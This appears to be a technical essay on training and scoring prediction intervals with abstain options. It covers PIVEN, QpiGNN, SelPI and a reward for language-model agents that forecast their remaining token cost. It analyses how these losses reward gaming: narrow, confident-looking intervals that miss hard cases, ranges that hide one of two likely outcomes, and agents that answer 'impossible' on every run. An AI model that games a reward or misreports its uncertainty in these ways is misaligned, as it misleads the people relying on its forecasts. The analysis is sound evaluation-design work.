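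*Tube Loss* (2024) argues that gradient descent cannot minimize a loss containing batch coverage. This is true if coverage is an exact count of hits, because its gradient is zero wherever it is defined. Only the width term then contributes to the gradient, so every update narrows the intervals that hit.

Simhavev, Katz and Rokach (2020), in *PIVEN*, describe the usual way out, which is to replace the hit indicator with a smooth function when computing coverage:

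$$k_{\text{soft}} = \sigma\big(s\,(y-l)\big)\;\sigma\big(s\,(u-y)\big).$$

Here σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and s sets how sharply it rises. The soft hit is close to 1 well inside the interval, 0.5 at a bound and close to 0 well outside. The width term still uses the exact indicator.

PIVEN's experiments on synthetic data use s = 160, which makes the smooth hit very steep at the bounds. Suppose the courier's delivery times have a standard deviation of 20 minutes and the network's targets are measured in standard deviations. A parcel that arrives one minute after the upper bound then counts as 0.0003 of a hit, and the slope there is about 1/750 of its value at the bound. At two minutes, the slope is less than a millionth of its value at the bound. The smooth hit therefore only helps with near misses. A distant miss has almost no effect on the coverage gradient and none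 on the width term, which ignores misses, so training does little to widen an interval that is badly wrong.

Simhayev and colleagues recognize part of this problem, warning that a network trained this way overfits to the inputs whose intervals contain the true value. Their method, PIVEN, adds a third output, v, between 0 and 1, which gives a single estimate vu + (1 − v)l between the interval's lower bound l and upper bound u. Half of the total loss is the error of this estimate on every input, including those whose intervals miss. This pulls a badly placed interval towards the true value, but it doesn't reward making the interval wide enough.

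They report intervals 5% to 17% narrower than those of the quality-driven loss and of a later extension of it. They tested on ten standard tabular datasets and two large image collections, one for estimating people's ages from photographs and one for estimating children's ages from hand X-rays. For the tabular data, they combined five networks and widened the result where the networks disagreed. Such results can show that a method meets its coverage target with less width, but mean width can also fall because the network gives difficult inputs narrow intervals that miss the true value.

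### Meeting the target by giving up on hard inputs

Suppose a batch contains 90 easy inputs, whose true values are uniform over a range of length 1, and 10 hard inputs, whose true values are uniform over a range of length 10. The network can distinguish the two kinds, and the nominal coverage level is 90%.

| Strategy | Width, easy | Width, hard | Coverage, easy | Coverage, hard | Batch coverage | Mean width |
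|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest 90% intervals | 0.9 | 9 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1.71 |
| Giving up on hard inputs | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.90 |

Both strategies meet the 90% target, but giving up coverage on the hard inputs cuts the mean width almost in half, to the smallest that reaches the target. Each unit of width adds one expected hit on an easy input but only a tenth of one on a hard input, so the network minimizes mean width by covering the easy inputs completely before widening any intervals on the others.

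Counting width only on hits doesn't remove the incentive to give up on hard cases. The mean width of the hits is 1.71 with honest intervals and 1.00 when the model gives up on the hard cases. The hard intervals could have any width as long as they missed, because the width of a miss isn't counted.

The result also holds if the true values are normally distributed instead of uniformly distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for the easy inputs and 10 for the hard ones. The intervals with the smallest mean width that reach 90% coverage over the batch cover about 97% of the easy values and 27% of the hard ones. Their mean width is 4.6, compared with 6.3 for intervals that cover 90% of the values in each group.

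The network has in effect abstained on the ten hard inputs, but its output doesn't show this. A model with an explicit abstain option would leave those questions unanswered, and its acceptance rate would be 90%. This network instead gives them the narrowest intervals in the batch, so anyone who takes width as a sign of uncertainty will trust them most. Batch coverage and mean width both look excellent, and the problem is visible only when coverage is checked separately for easy and hard inputs.

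The better the network can distinguish easy inputs from hard ones, the more it can gain in this way. Scoring each interval separately removes the incentive. The mean Winkler score is about 1.8 for the honest intervals and 5.9 for the other strategy, even if that strategy's answers on hard inputs are well-placed medians.

### QpiGNN

A recent loss combines a batch target with a penalty on each miss. Park, Song and Lim (2026), in *Quantile-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Graph Neural Networks*, developed QpiGNN for data arranged as a network, such as counties linked to their neighbours. One output predicts the value and another predicts half the width of the interval around it. The loss is

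$$\mathcal{L} = \big(c-(1-\alpha)\big)^2 + \bar d + \lambda\,\bar w,$$

where d̄ is the mean distance by which the intervals miss, counting hits as zero, and w̄ is the mean width.

The published training algorithm counts hits exactly, so the coverage term provides no useful gradient. If the code follows it, only the other two terms train the bounds, and the nominal level matters only through the choice of λ. Extending an interval by one unit on each side adds 2λ to the loss and removes one unit of miss distance whenever the true value is still outside. The two effects balance when the probability of a miss is 2λ. Above λ = 0.5, that probability would have to exceed 1, so shrinking the interval always lowers the loss.

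The experiments have a tipping point in the same place as the calculation. On one synthetic network, coverage stayed at 96% or more until λ reached about 0.5, then fell quickly. Below that point the calculation fits less well. It gives 80% coverage at λ = 0.1, but the measured coverage was between 98% and 100% on all 19 datasets, possibly because training stopped after 500 passes, before the intervals had finished shrinking.

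Park and colleagues recommend tuning λ for each dataset and found that the best values were between about 0.2 and 0.5. With tuning, coverage on the ten real datasets was between 93% and 100%, against a target of 90%. With λ fixed at 0.5, coverage dropped to 59% on a network of Twitch users and 51% on one of the Wikipedia networks.

QpiGNN's main reported result is 22% higher coverage and 50% narrower intervals than the baselines on average. That average combines baselines with opposite faults. One covered only 22% of the values on a Wikipedia network, while another covered every value with intervals several times wider than QpiGNN's. QpiGNN's intervals can also be wider than those of a well-calibrated baseline. For county unemployment, relaxed quantile regression covered 90% of the values with a mean width of 0.38, while tuned QpiGNN covered 100% with a mean width of 0.73.

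Removing parts of the loss gave clearer results. With only the width term, the intervals shrank to almost nothing and coverage was zero on all nine synthetic datasets. Without the width term, every dataset had coverage of at least 97% but wider intervals than with the full loss.

Park and colleagues also state a theorem that giving each node its own 90% interval produces the narrowest intervals with 90% coverage over the whole network. The theorem assumes that every true value has a continuous distribution, symmetric around the prediction. The hard-inputs example meets these conditions but contradicts the theorem, because giving up on the hard inputs achieves the same coverage with about half the width. The conclusion would hold if the 90% requirement applied to each node separately.

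The miss-distance term discourages giving up only if λ is small enough. In the uniform example, giving up has a loss of 0.25 + 0.9λ, and the honest intervals have a loss of about 0.005 + 1.71λ. Giving up therefore has the lower loss once λ exceeds about 0.30, which is inside the range that tuning selected. The published results report coverage over all test nodes together, so they can't show whether this happened.

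### The criterion as a yardstick

Researchers still use the CWC to evaluate intervals. *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (2025) uses the multiplicative version as its primary measure, with η = 50.

In *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration*, Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026) compared 13 calibration metrics on 26 datasets. The metrics often disagreed about the same predictions, so someone could choose one that makes a particular method look good. The researchers judged the CWC and the expected normalized calibration error, which compares predicted standard deviations with actual errors, to be the most dependable. Their benchmark tests how well a metric ranks existing predictions. A metric can do this well and still be a bad training loss, because training optimizes the model against the metric and can exploit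 its flaws.

The zero-width flaw can distort rankings even when no model was trained on the criterion. Park and colleagues report a multiplicative CWC with the gentler setting η = 10, where lower scores are better. On their largest Wikipedia network, a quantile-regression baseline scored 0.75 while covering 44% of the values with a mean width of 0.01. QpiGNN with λ = 0.1 scored worse, at 0.80, although it covered all of the values with a width of 0.54.

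## Training an interval and an abstain option under an acceptance budget

Rubi and Katz's SelPI method lets a network openly decline hard inputs instead of giving narrow intervals that miss the true value. It adds an abstain option to PIVEN, which outputs an interval and a single estimate inside it, and trains all three under one loss. The user chooses in advance the share of inputs the model should answer, called the acceptance budget.

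### The loss, term by term

The abstain decision comes from a gate, an extra output g between 0 and 1. During training g is a weight, so an input with g = 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with g = 0.1. After training, the model answers when g reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. The loss for the interval is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = W_g + \lambda\sqrt{n\bar g}\,\max\big(0,(1-\alpha)-c_g\big)^2 + \mu\,\max\big(0,\,b-\bar g\big)^2,$$

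where n is the batch size, ḡ is the mean gate value and b is the budget. W_g is the mean width of the intervals that hit and c_g is the coverage (computed with smooth hits), both weighted by the gate.

The first two terms handle width and coverage as PIVEN does, but on accepted inputs. The third penalizes an acceptance rate below the budget. A separate loss trains the estimate on its squared error, averaged with the gate's weights.

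Half of the total loss comes from a second set of interval and estimate outputs, which SelPI trains on every input and discards after training. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) introduced both these extra outputs and the acceptance penalty. Geifman and El-Yaniv warn that without the extra outputs, a network concentrates on part of the training set before it has learned useful features, and tends to overfit to the wrong part. In SelPI, removing them raised the error of the accepted estimates by a median of 2.0%. Adding a gate to an already trained, frozen PIVEN network, instead of training the two together, raised it by 5.6%, so most of the benefit of joint training comes from letting the gate influence how the network trains.

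Rubi and Katz also tried leaving out the coverage penalty for the first fifth of training. In some runs the upper bound fell below the lower one and stayed there, so they apply every penalty from the start.

### Why the budget prevents abstaining on everything

Width, coverage and the error of the estimate are averaged over accepted inputs, so they improve when the gate rejects a hard one. Without a budget, the best gate would accept only the easiest inputs. With a budget of 70% and μ = 32, the default in both methods, closing the gate completely adds 32 × 0.7² = 15.7 to the loss. Rubi and Katz measure widths in standard deviations of the target, and plain PIVEN's mean width was below 3 on every dataset, so narrower intervals can't offset that penalty.

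Poor coverage early in training could still favor closing the gate, because the coverage penalty shrinks with the number of accepted inputs. With λ = 40 and a batch of 256, which some of the experiments used, coverage 20 points too low adds a penalty of 40 × 16 × 0.04 = 25.6 at full acceptance. Closing the gate would remove more loss than it adds. But widening the intervals removes the same penalty while adding far less loss, so complete abstention doesn't minimize the loss.

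The acceptance penalty is weak near the budget. If answering another 1% of the inputs raises the mean width by 0.01, the interval loss is lowest when the acceptance rate is 1/64, or about 1.6 percentage points, below the budget. Moving to test data adds further error to the acceptance rate. On an image-classification dataset, Geifman and El-Yaniv's networks answered 77% of test images with a budget of 70%, and 91% with a budget of 95%.

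Both methods therefore choose the threshold after training. For a 70% budget, they pick the value that 70% of the gate's outputs on a validation set meet or exceed. The validation set needs only inputs, not true values. Under Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound, 1,000 validation inputs are enough to bring the acceptance rate within 4.3 percentage points of the budget with 95% probability.

That holds only if new inputs resemble the validation set. The budget rules out complete abstention only on the data used to set the threshold. When Rubi and Katz estimated children's bone age from X-rays with a 30% budget, SelPI abstained on all 200 test images. They attribute this to the small test set, but if each image had a 30% chance of acceptance, the probability of rejecting all 200 would be about 10⁻³¹. A poorly chosen threshold or a difference between the validation and test images is a more likely explanation.

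### Two gates and their joint acceptance rate

When a model answers with an interval and an estimate, the interval can miss the true value, or it can contain the true value while the estimate is near the wrong end, as when a courier's model answers "20–50 minutes, probably 22" and the parcel takes 48. The full version of SelPI trains one gate on the interval loss and another on the estimate's loss, which Rubi and Katz call the value loss. Each gate has its own budget, and the model answers only if both accept.

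Two budgets of 90% don't determine how many questions the model answers. For 100 questions, each gate rejects 10:

| Overlap between the rejected questions | Questions answered |
|---|---|
| Both gates reject the same 10 | 90 |
| The gates reject independently | 81 on average |
| The gates reject 20 different questions | 80 |

The lower limit is a Fréchet bound. If the budgets are b₁ and b₂, the joint acceptance rate is at least b₁ + b₂ − 1. SelPI adds a penalty when the joint rate falls below this floor:

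$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Fr}} = \lambda_{\text{Fr}}\,\max\big(0,\; b_1+b_2-1-\overline{g_1g_2}\big)^2.$$

Even with the penalty, the gates can reject disjoint sets of inputs, which Rubi and Katz say they are free to do without it. Gates that do so while meeting their 90% budgets answer 80% of inputs and incur no penalty. Since g₁g₂ is never below g₁ + g₂ − 1, the penalty can be positive only when at least one gate has fallen below its own budget. The penalty therefore reinforces the two budgets but does not make the gates agree. This reinforcement may matter most for the value gate, because the published value loss has no budget term, although Rubi and Katz tuned a budget weight for that gate.

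The floor also drops to zero when the budgets are as low as 50% each, the lowest setting in their search. The gates could then accept opposite halves of the data, and the model would abstain on everything while still meeting both budgets.

### Experiments on 18 tabular benchmarks

The 18 datasets have between 308 and about 582,000 rows and include data on concrete strength, diamond prices and taxi trips. Rubi and Katz used a nominal level of 95% and trained a separate model for each of ten budgets from 30% to 95%, with five random splits of nearly every dataset.

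Their main comparison keeps the trained network fixed and changes only the rule for abstaining. One rule uses the learned gate. Another abstains on the widest intervals. An oracle, which no real model could match, ranks inputs by the loss they turned out to incur. Judged by the Winkler score, the gate beat the width rule on all 18 datasets and closed a median of 87% of the gap to the oracle. (The 87% comes from a version with a single gate, so it is no evidence that two are needed.)

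At an acceptance rate of about 70%, median coverage was 94.6% with the gate and 88.7% with the width rule. The gate accepted intervals that were 9.3% wider, but it cut the penalty for misses by 71%. At this nominal level, each unit by which the true value falls outside the interval adds as much penalty as 40 units of width, so the lower miss penalty is well worth the extra width.

However, the design favours the gate over a width rule. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) point out in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that predictions on rejected inputs don't count towards the error and can be arbitrary. SelPI's final interval outputs likewise get little training on inputs that the gate rejects. If some of those intervals are narrow and wrong, a width rule applied to the same network will accept them.

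A separately trained PIVEN network with a width rule is a fairer baseline. At 70% acceptance, SelPI's estimates had a lower error than this baseline's on 14 of the 18 datasets, and the median reduction across all 18 was about 4%. On one of the other four, SelPI's error was more than twice as large as the baseline's. This comparison covers only the estimates, where a width rule does comparatively well, so the gate's advantage on intervals could be larger.

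At 70% acceptance, SelPI also had lower errors than SelectiveNet, which gives estimates without intervals, on 14 of 18 datasets. Some of this advantage reflects a better underlying network. On the smallest dataset, SelectiveNet's error when it answered everything was about four times PIVEN's.

SelPI did poorly on the largest image task, estimating age from photographs. At acceptance rates between 70% and 80%, the typical two-gate SelPI model had an average error of 8.16 years, compared with 6.29 for SelectiveNet. PIVEN had an average error of 7.68 years when predicting an age for every photograph, so SelPI did worse even though it abstained on at least a fifth of them.

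The accepted intervals have no coverage guarantee because abstaining breaks the exchangeability that conformal prediction requires, as Rubi and Katz note. They suggest calibrating on accepted inputs only, but haven't tried it. On the six largest datasets, accepted intervals of different widths had nearly the same coverage. On the smallest dataset, coverage differed by up to 37.5 percentage points between width groups, though a 30% budget there leaves only nine test inputs per split.

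### Why width predicts large errors but not misses

Rubi and Katz used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to measure how well several signals predict each kind of failure. For width and misses, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen miss has a wider interval than a randomly chosen hit, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that every miss has a wider interval than every hit, 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means that misses tend to have narrower intervals. A large error is a hit where the estimate's error was above the median for hits.

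| Signal | AUROC for misses | AUROC for large errors |
|---|---|---|
| Interval width | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Gate trained on the interval loss | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Gate trained on the value loss | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Disagreement among five networks' estimates | 0.58 | 0.61 |

The 0.72 follows largely from geometry. When an interval hits, the true value and the estimate both lie inside it, so the error can't exceed the width. A 10-minute interval that hits can't have a 12-minute error, however uncertain the prediction is. The error on a miss has no such limit. Among equally uncertain parcels, those with narrower intervals are more likely to be misses.

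Suppose the courier's model gives 50 intervals that are 10 minutes wide and 50 that are 25 minutes wide. Seven narrow intervals and three wide ones miss. The estimate is always the midpoint, and when an interval hits, the true time is equally likely to be anywhere inside it. The median error among hits is 3.6 minutes, and about 12 of the 43 narrow hits and 33 of the 47 wide hits exceed it. The AUROC of width is 0.72 for these larger errors and 0.39 for misses, close to the values in the experiments. Abstaining on every wide interval would lower coverage from 90% to 86%.

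This pattern is a sign of badly set widths. *Improving Conditional Coverage via Orthogonal Quantile Regression* (Feldman, Bates and Romano, 2021) proves that if intervals have the nominal coverage at every input and outcomes are continuous, an interval's width is independent of whether it contains the outcome. Using width to predict misses would then give an AUROC of 0.5. Wider intervals can also miss more often than narrow ones. In the paper's simulation, a neural network's intervals for a majority group had a mean width of 1.55 and covered 80% of the values, while those for a more variable minority had a mean width of 6.45 and covered only 68%. Abstaining on wide intervals would have raised coverage among the remaining predictions.

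The loss may partly explain the 0.38. SelPI inherits PIVEN's penalty on average coverage, which can reward a network for giving hard inputs narrow intervals that miss. The result might not hold for networks trained on the Winkler score, which Rubi and Katz did not test.

If all intervals were honest and the model's beliefs differed only in scale, the expected Winkler loss would be proportional to width, and abstaining on the widest intervals would be exactly right. For real models, the rule is reasonable when the aim is to avoid large errors in the estimate, because width predicted those better than either gate did. When the aim is to avoid misses, the first step should be to compare the coverage of narrow and wide intervals on held-out data. If the narrow ones miss more often, the width rule discards the answers that are more likely to be hits. Feldman and colleagues try to repair the intervals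 themselves by adding a training penalty for correlation between width and hits. In their simulation, the penalty raised coverage to 86% for the majority and 83% for the minority.

### A budget compared with a price for abstaining

Instead of a budget, the designer can set a fixed penalty for each abstention. By Chow's rule, the model then abstains when its expected loss on a question exceeds the penalty. Setting the penalty requires expressing the harm of an abstention in the units of the loss, which Franc and colleagues observe is difficult when the two come in different physical units. A courier, for example, would have to weigh minutes of error against a customer's annoyance at getting no forecast. A budget avoids this conversion and instead requires a target share, which might come from the number of cases that staff can handle by hand, and a sample of inputs typical of those to come.

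On a fixed population, a penalty for abstaining and an acceptance budget lead to the same kind of rule. Franc and colleagues prove for classifiers that minimizing total loss with the penalty and minimizing error under the budget both mean rejecting inputs whose expected loss is above a threshold. Denis and colleagues show the same for regression with squared error.

They diverge when the share of hard inputs changes. Suppose the courier's expected loss is 20 on a city parcel and 80 on a country parcel, and 20% of parcels go to the country. A price of 50 and a budget of 80% both make the model answer for the city and abstain for the country. Then the mix changes:

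| Country share | Price of 50, or threshold left as it was | Threshold reset to answer 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | answers 95%, mean loss 20 | answers 80%, mean loss 20 |
| 20% | answers 80%, mean loss 20 | answers 80%, mean loss 20 |
| 50% | answers 50%, mean loss 20 | answers 80%, mean loss 42.5 |

With a fixed penalty for abstaining, the quality of the answers stays constant and the number of abstentions varies. With a budget that the firm keeps enforcing, the abstention rate stays constant and the quality varies. The model must then answer for 30 of every 50 country parcels when those become common, and decline easy city parcels when country parcels become rare. SelPI sets its threshold once, on validation data, so after deployment it behaves like a fixed penalty and the budget no longer controls the acceptance rate.

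All of this assumes that the model recognizes the new hard inputs. To test this, Rubi and Katz found the input variable most closely linked to error in each dataset, then examined the fifth of the test data where that variable was highest. The gate's abstention rate was a median of 19 points higher there, compared with 5 points for the width rule. But the test data came from the same source as the training set, and they chose the variable by looking at the errors.

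Other methods have done worse on harder tests. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, evaluated ten ways of producing 90% intervals from images, some of which abstained on inputs unlike the training data. In one task, networks trained on images of hearts at the end of a contraction had to estimate the heart's volume just before a contraction, when it is larger. Methods that were well calibrated without a shift had coverage far below 90% on many of the shifted datasets. The methods that could abstain did relatively well but were still overconfident in many cases.

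Noskov and colleagues have the model answer only when its estimated variance is below the penalty for abstaining by some margin. The margin grows as nearby training examples become scarcer, and where there are almost none, the model abstains whatever its variance estimate.

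## A reward for agents that estimate their remaining cost, and the answers it favours

An agent is a language model that works through a task over many turns, for example by searching, editing files or placing orders. It can run out of time, money or tokens (the word fragments used to measure a model's input and output) before it finishes. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate at each turn how much more they would use. The agent gives a range, or answers "impossible" if it predicts that it will fail or exceed its budget.

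"Impossible" is an unusual abstain answer because it can be wrong. An agent that answers "I don't know" makes no claim about the task, but one that answers "impossible" on a run that would otherwise succeed is mistaken and may lead someone to stop the run.

### The score and the training reward

Lin and colleagues first record a complete run. They then replay it up to the end of each turn except the last, and ask the model for its forecast. The true remaining cost is known by then, and it doesn't include the tokens used for forecasting. Replaying also prevents the agent from adjusting its spending to make its forecast come true.

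If the range runs from L to H and the true remaining cost is r, the score on a run that succeeds is

$$S = \mathbf{1}\{L\le r\le H\}\cdot\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{H-L}{r}\Big).$$

The second factor, tightness, is 1 for a range of zero width and 0 for a range at least as wide as the true cost. The score counts only runs that succeed, and "impossible" earns zero on those. An agent trained on this score alone should therefore never answer "impossible", because any range earns at least as much.

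The reward used for training adds a payment for correct warnings. It pays 1.8 × S for a range when the run succeeds and 0.2 for "impossible" when it doesn't. Everything else earns zero, including malformed ranges. Suppose that an agent would need another 1,000 tokens if its run succeeded:

| Answer | Score, run succeeds | Training reward, run succeeds | Training reward, run fails |
|---|---|---|---|
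| 900–1,200 | 0.70 | 1.26 | 0 |
| 600–1,200 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 400–1,500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,050–1,150 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "impossible" | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

The range 400–1,500 is a hit but earns no more than the narrow miss below it.

A perfect range earns nine times as much as a correct "impossible", although the training prompt describes the judgement of whether the task can finish as "most important". The prompt also includes an instruction to make the range as tight as possible while still covering the true value. Neither the prompt nor the reward specifies a nominal coverage level, so the reward alone determines what coverage the model should aim for.

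### The best range when the scale is fixed

The calculation is easier if the width is divided by a fixed number W instead of the true cost. The reward is then hit × (1 − width/W), floored at zero. Let f be the density of the agent's belief about the cost, and P the probability that it gives to the range. The expected reward is

$$P\,\Big(1-\frac{H-L}{W}\Big).$$

Moving a bound outwards by one token raises P by the density at that bound, but lowers the tightness by 1/W on every hit. Setting the derivative for each bound to zero gives

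$$f(L)=f(H)=\frac{P}{W-(H-L)}.$$

The density is the same at both ends, so for a belief with a single peak the best range is the shortest one with its coverage. Nothing in the condition fixes what that coverage is. It depends on how uncertain the agent is compared with W, as these results for a normal belief show:

| Standard deviation | Best width | Coverage | Expected reward | Expected reward of the central 90% interval |
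|---|---|---|---|---|
| W/10 | 0.30W | 87% | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| W/4 | 0.44W | 62% | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| W/2 | 0.48W | 37% | 0.19 | 0 |

An agent that is fairly sure of the cost loses almost no expected reward by giving an honest 90% interval. If the agent's standard deviation is W/4, the honest interval more than halves its expected reward, and at W/2 the interval is wider than W and earns nothing. The reward therefore trains the agent to give intervals with the lowest coverage when it is most uncertain.

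The uncertainty doubles between the last two rows, but the best range widens by only about a tenth. For any belief with a single peak, the best width never exceeds W/2, however little the agent knows. So someone who reads the width as a measure of uncertainty would barely notice the difference between a moderately uncertain agent and one that is close to guessing.

Low coverage after training on such a reward is therefore weak evidence that the training failed. Lin and colleagues report 47% coverage for one of their trained models, and the simplified reward favours the same coverage when the standard deviation is about 0.37W.

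### Dividing by the true cost

In the actual reward, the same width is penalised less when the true cost is higher. A range 300 tokens wide has a tightness of 0.4 if the true cost is 500 tokens and 0.8 if it is 1,500. This moves the best range upwards.

The expected score is the integral of (1 − (H − L)/r) f(r) from L to H, and the condition for the best bounds becomes

$$f(H)\,\frac{L}{H}=f(L)\,\frac{2L-H}{L}.$$

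The fraction on the left is always larger than the one on the right, because L² − H(2L − H) equals (H − L)², so the density is lower at the upper bound than at the lower bound. If the belief has a single peak, the range extends further into the unlikely high values than into the unlikely low ones.

For a normal belief with a mean of 1,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 250, the shift is small. The best range is about 829–1,265, compared with 782–1,218 when W is fixed at 1,000, and coverage stays close to 61%. A flatter belief produces a much larger shift. If the agent thinks every cost between 500 and 1,500 tokens is equally likely, its best range is 963–1,500, which covers the top 54% of the possibilities.

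(Dividing the whole Winkler loss by the true value has the opposite effect, because that also makes misses at high values cheaper.)

The upward shift may be useful. Untrained models underestimate the remaining cost more often than they overestimate it, according to Lin and colleagues, so the reward counteracts an existing bias. But it raises estimates just as strongly in a model that never had this bias or has already lost it.

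The division also limits how wide a sensible range can be. The range 400–1,500, for example, has a width of 1,100, so it earns nothing if the true cost is below 1,100. Raising the lower bound to 750 excludes only values that would have earned nothing, and it increases the tightness for all the others. The same argument applies to every range whose upper bound is more than twice its lower bound, so the best range never spans more than a factor of two.

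An agent early in a long task may need a range much wider than a factor of two. Suppose it believes the cost is between 500 and 2,500 tokens, with equal probability for equal ratios, so that 500–1,000 is as likely as 1,000–2,000. If the upper bound of its range is q times the lower bound, the expected score is proportional to ln q − (q − 1)²/q. This is highest when q² = q + 1, so the best q is the golden ratio, about 1.62. A range such as 1,000–1,618 has a 30% chance of containing the cost and an expected score of 0.15. The honest 90% interval, 542–2,307, has an expected score of 0.02.

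The reward also works poorly when an agent's beliefs have two peaks. An agent might expect to need about 500 tokens if its next step works and about 2,000 if it doesn't. The range 500–2,000 scores 0 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, so the agent does better by giving a narrow range around just one outcome, which leaves the reader unaware of the other.

### Subtracting the width instead

A natural alternative is to subtract the width from the hit instead of multiplying the two. The reward is then hit − c × width, where c is a price per unit of width, and its expected value is

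$$\int_L^H \big(f(y)-c\big)\,dy.$$

Including a value in the range adds its density to the expected reward and subtracts c, so the best range contains exactly the values whose density exceeds c. Rice, Lumley and Szpiro (2008), in *Trading Bias for Precision*, give this rule for the equivalent loss, which is the width plus a fixed penalty for a miss. They consider the penalty hard to choose because it has the units of one divided by a density and its meaning changes with the amount of data.

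If the density is below c everywhere, any interval wider than a single point has a negative expected reward, so the best answer is a single point. Suppose the courier rewards a hit with 1 and deducts 0.02 per minute of width. If a parcel is equally likely to arrive at any time in a 40-minute window, the density is 0.025 per minute, and the best interval is the full window, which always hits and earns 0.2. If the window is 60 minutes long, the density is about 0.017 and the full window earns −0.2. The model should then answer with a single point, which almost surely misses and earns 0. Coverage therefore drops from 100% to zero once the window is longer than 50 minutes.

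The product form doesn't have this tipping point, because a single point earns nothing under it, so some width is always better. With c set to 1/W and a normal belief, the difference form favours 90% coverage when the standard deviation is W/10 and 67% when it is W/4, both slightly higher than under the product form. At W/2, the best interval under the difference form is a single point, while the product form still favours 37% coverage.

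When the model gives a single point for this reason, it is in effect abstaining, but the answer looks very confident. Adding a separate abstain answer with a small positive reward would fix this, because the model would then get more reward for abstaining openly than for giving a single point. With an abstain reward of 0.1, the courier's model would give the full window if it was 45 minutes or shorter and abstain if it was longer.

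### The paradox of Casella, Hwang and Robert

Casella, Hwang and Robert (1993), in *A Paradox in Decision-Theoretic Interval Estimation*, examined the same trade-off between an interval's width and how often it contains the true value. They studied Student's t interval, the textbook confidence interval for the mean of normal data with unknown variance. Cutting this interval to zero length whenever the sample is noisy enough gives a lower expected loss than always reporting the usual interval. Owen describes this result, which goes back to the statistician James Berger.

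The density rule explains why. Suppose the courier estimates its mean delivery time from ten parcels, starts from the standard uninformative prior, and again pays 1 for a hit and deducts 0.02 per minute. The table gives the best interval's width for different sample standard deviations:

| Sample standard deviation (minutes) | Best width (minutes) | Width of the usual 95% interval (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
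| 20 | 19 | 29 |
| 40 | 23 | 57 |
| 60 | 8 | 86 |
| 62 | 0 | 89 |

As the data get noisier, the interval first widens, as it should, and then narrows. Above a standard deviation of about 61 minutes its width is zero, so the noisiest samples produce the most precise-looking answers. Rice and colleagues attribute this to the loss, in which the penalty for width can grow without limit but the reward for a hit can't.

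Casella and colleagues solve this by limiting the width penalty too, passing the width through a function that rises from 0 towards 1. If the courier deducts width/(width + 50) instead of 0.02 per minute, the 60-minute window earns 1 − 60/110 = 0.45, and the full window earns more than a single point, however long the window is. BAGEN's tightness has a similar effect because its floor at zero stops any range from earning a negative reward, so the agent has no reason to give a single point instead.

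Kabaila (2012), in *Note on a paradox in decision-theoretic interval estimation*, repairs the loss differently, by dividing the width by the true standard deviation σ of the data. The penalty per minute of width then falls as the noise rises, and with a suitable weight on hits, the best answer is exactly the usual t interval. Applying this to predictions would equalize coverage. For normal beliefs, deducting 0.103 × width/σ makes the 90% interval best at every level of uncertainty.

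σ is difficult to obtain, because one parcel has only one delivery time, which doesn't show how uncertain that time was beforehand. If the model supplied σ itself, it could reduce the penalty by exaggerating σ. BAGEN instead divides by the true cost, which is always available but measures the size of the task rather than the uncertainty about it. Two tasks of 1,000 tokens get the same penalty per token of width, even if one was routine and the other's token use was very hard to predict.

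Kabaila doesn't recommend his own repair for general use, and argues against combining width and coverage in one linear formula. He prefers to fix the minimum coverage and then minimize the expected width. Owen has a related objection: whoever sets the penalty on width also sets the coverage level, without stating it and perhaps without knowing it. The Winkler score avoids that problem because the designer states the level in its formula.

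### When "impossible" is the better answer

So far the run was certain to succeed. Now let p be the probability that it fails, V the average score of the agent's ranges on runs that succeed (with misses counted as zero), and w the payment for a correct "impossible". A range earns (1 − p)V on average and "impossible" earns pw, so the agent should answer "impossible" when

$$p>\frac{V}{V+w}.$$

BAGEN's weights of 1.8 and 0.2 are equivalent to w = 0.2/1.8 = 0.11. The table gives the threshold for that weight and two others:

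| Average score of ranges, V | w = 1 | w = 0.15 | w = 0.11 (BAGEN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 4% | 21% | 26% |
| 0.15 | 13% | 50% | 57% |
| 0.60 | 38% | 80% | 84% |

A reward of w = 1 for a correct "impossible" is too high. It matches the reward for a perfect range, but real ranges earn far less. An agent with V = 0.15 should then declare a task impossible whenever its chance of failing exceeds 13%, so it would abandon many runs that are very likely to succeed. Setting w = 0.15 raises the threshold to a reasonable 50%.

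The threshold stays reasonable only while V stays about the same. If training improves the ranges until V is 0.6, the threshold rises to 80%, and the agent should still give a cost range for a run that it thinks has a 75% chance of failing. Keeping the threshold at 50% requires w to equal V, so the designer would have to quadruple w during training.

The threshold also varies within a single run, so the agent's "impossible" doesn't correspond to any fixed probability of failure. V is low early on, when the agent knows little about the remaining cost, and rises as its estimate improves. If the chance of failure is 60% throughout, an agent trained with BAGEN's weights should say "impossible" while its V is 0.15 and switch to a range once V reaches 0.6. An observer would conclude that the task had become feasible, when only the cost estimate had improved.

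### How a poor estimator ends up always abstaining

BAGEN's training data contain equal numbers of successful and failed runs. If a model can't yet tell them apart, it should treat every run as having a 50% chance of failure. When V is below 0.11, BAGEN's weights put the threshold below 50%, so the model's best policy is to say "impossible" every time.

The untrained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was in that position. Its average training reward was 0.021, and the published figures imply that V was about 0.04 when it gave a range on a feasible run. Answering "impossible" every time earns 0.2 on half of the questions, for an average of 0.100, almost five times the untrained model's average. A model that switches to this policy no longer samples ranges, so it can't learn to improve them.

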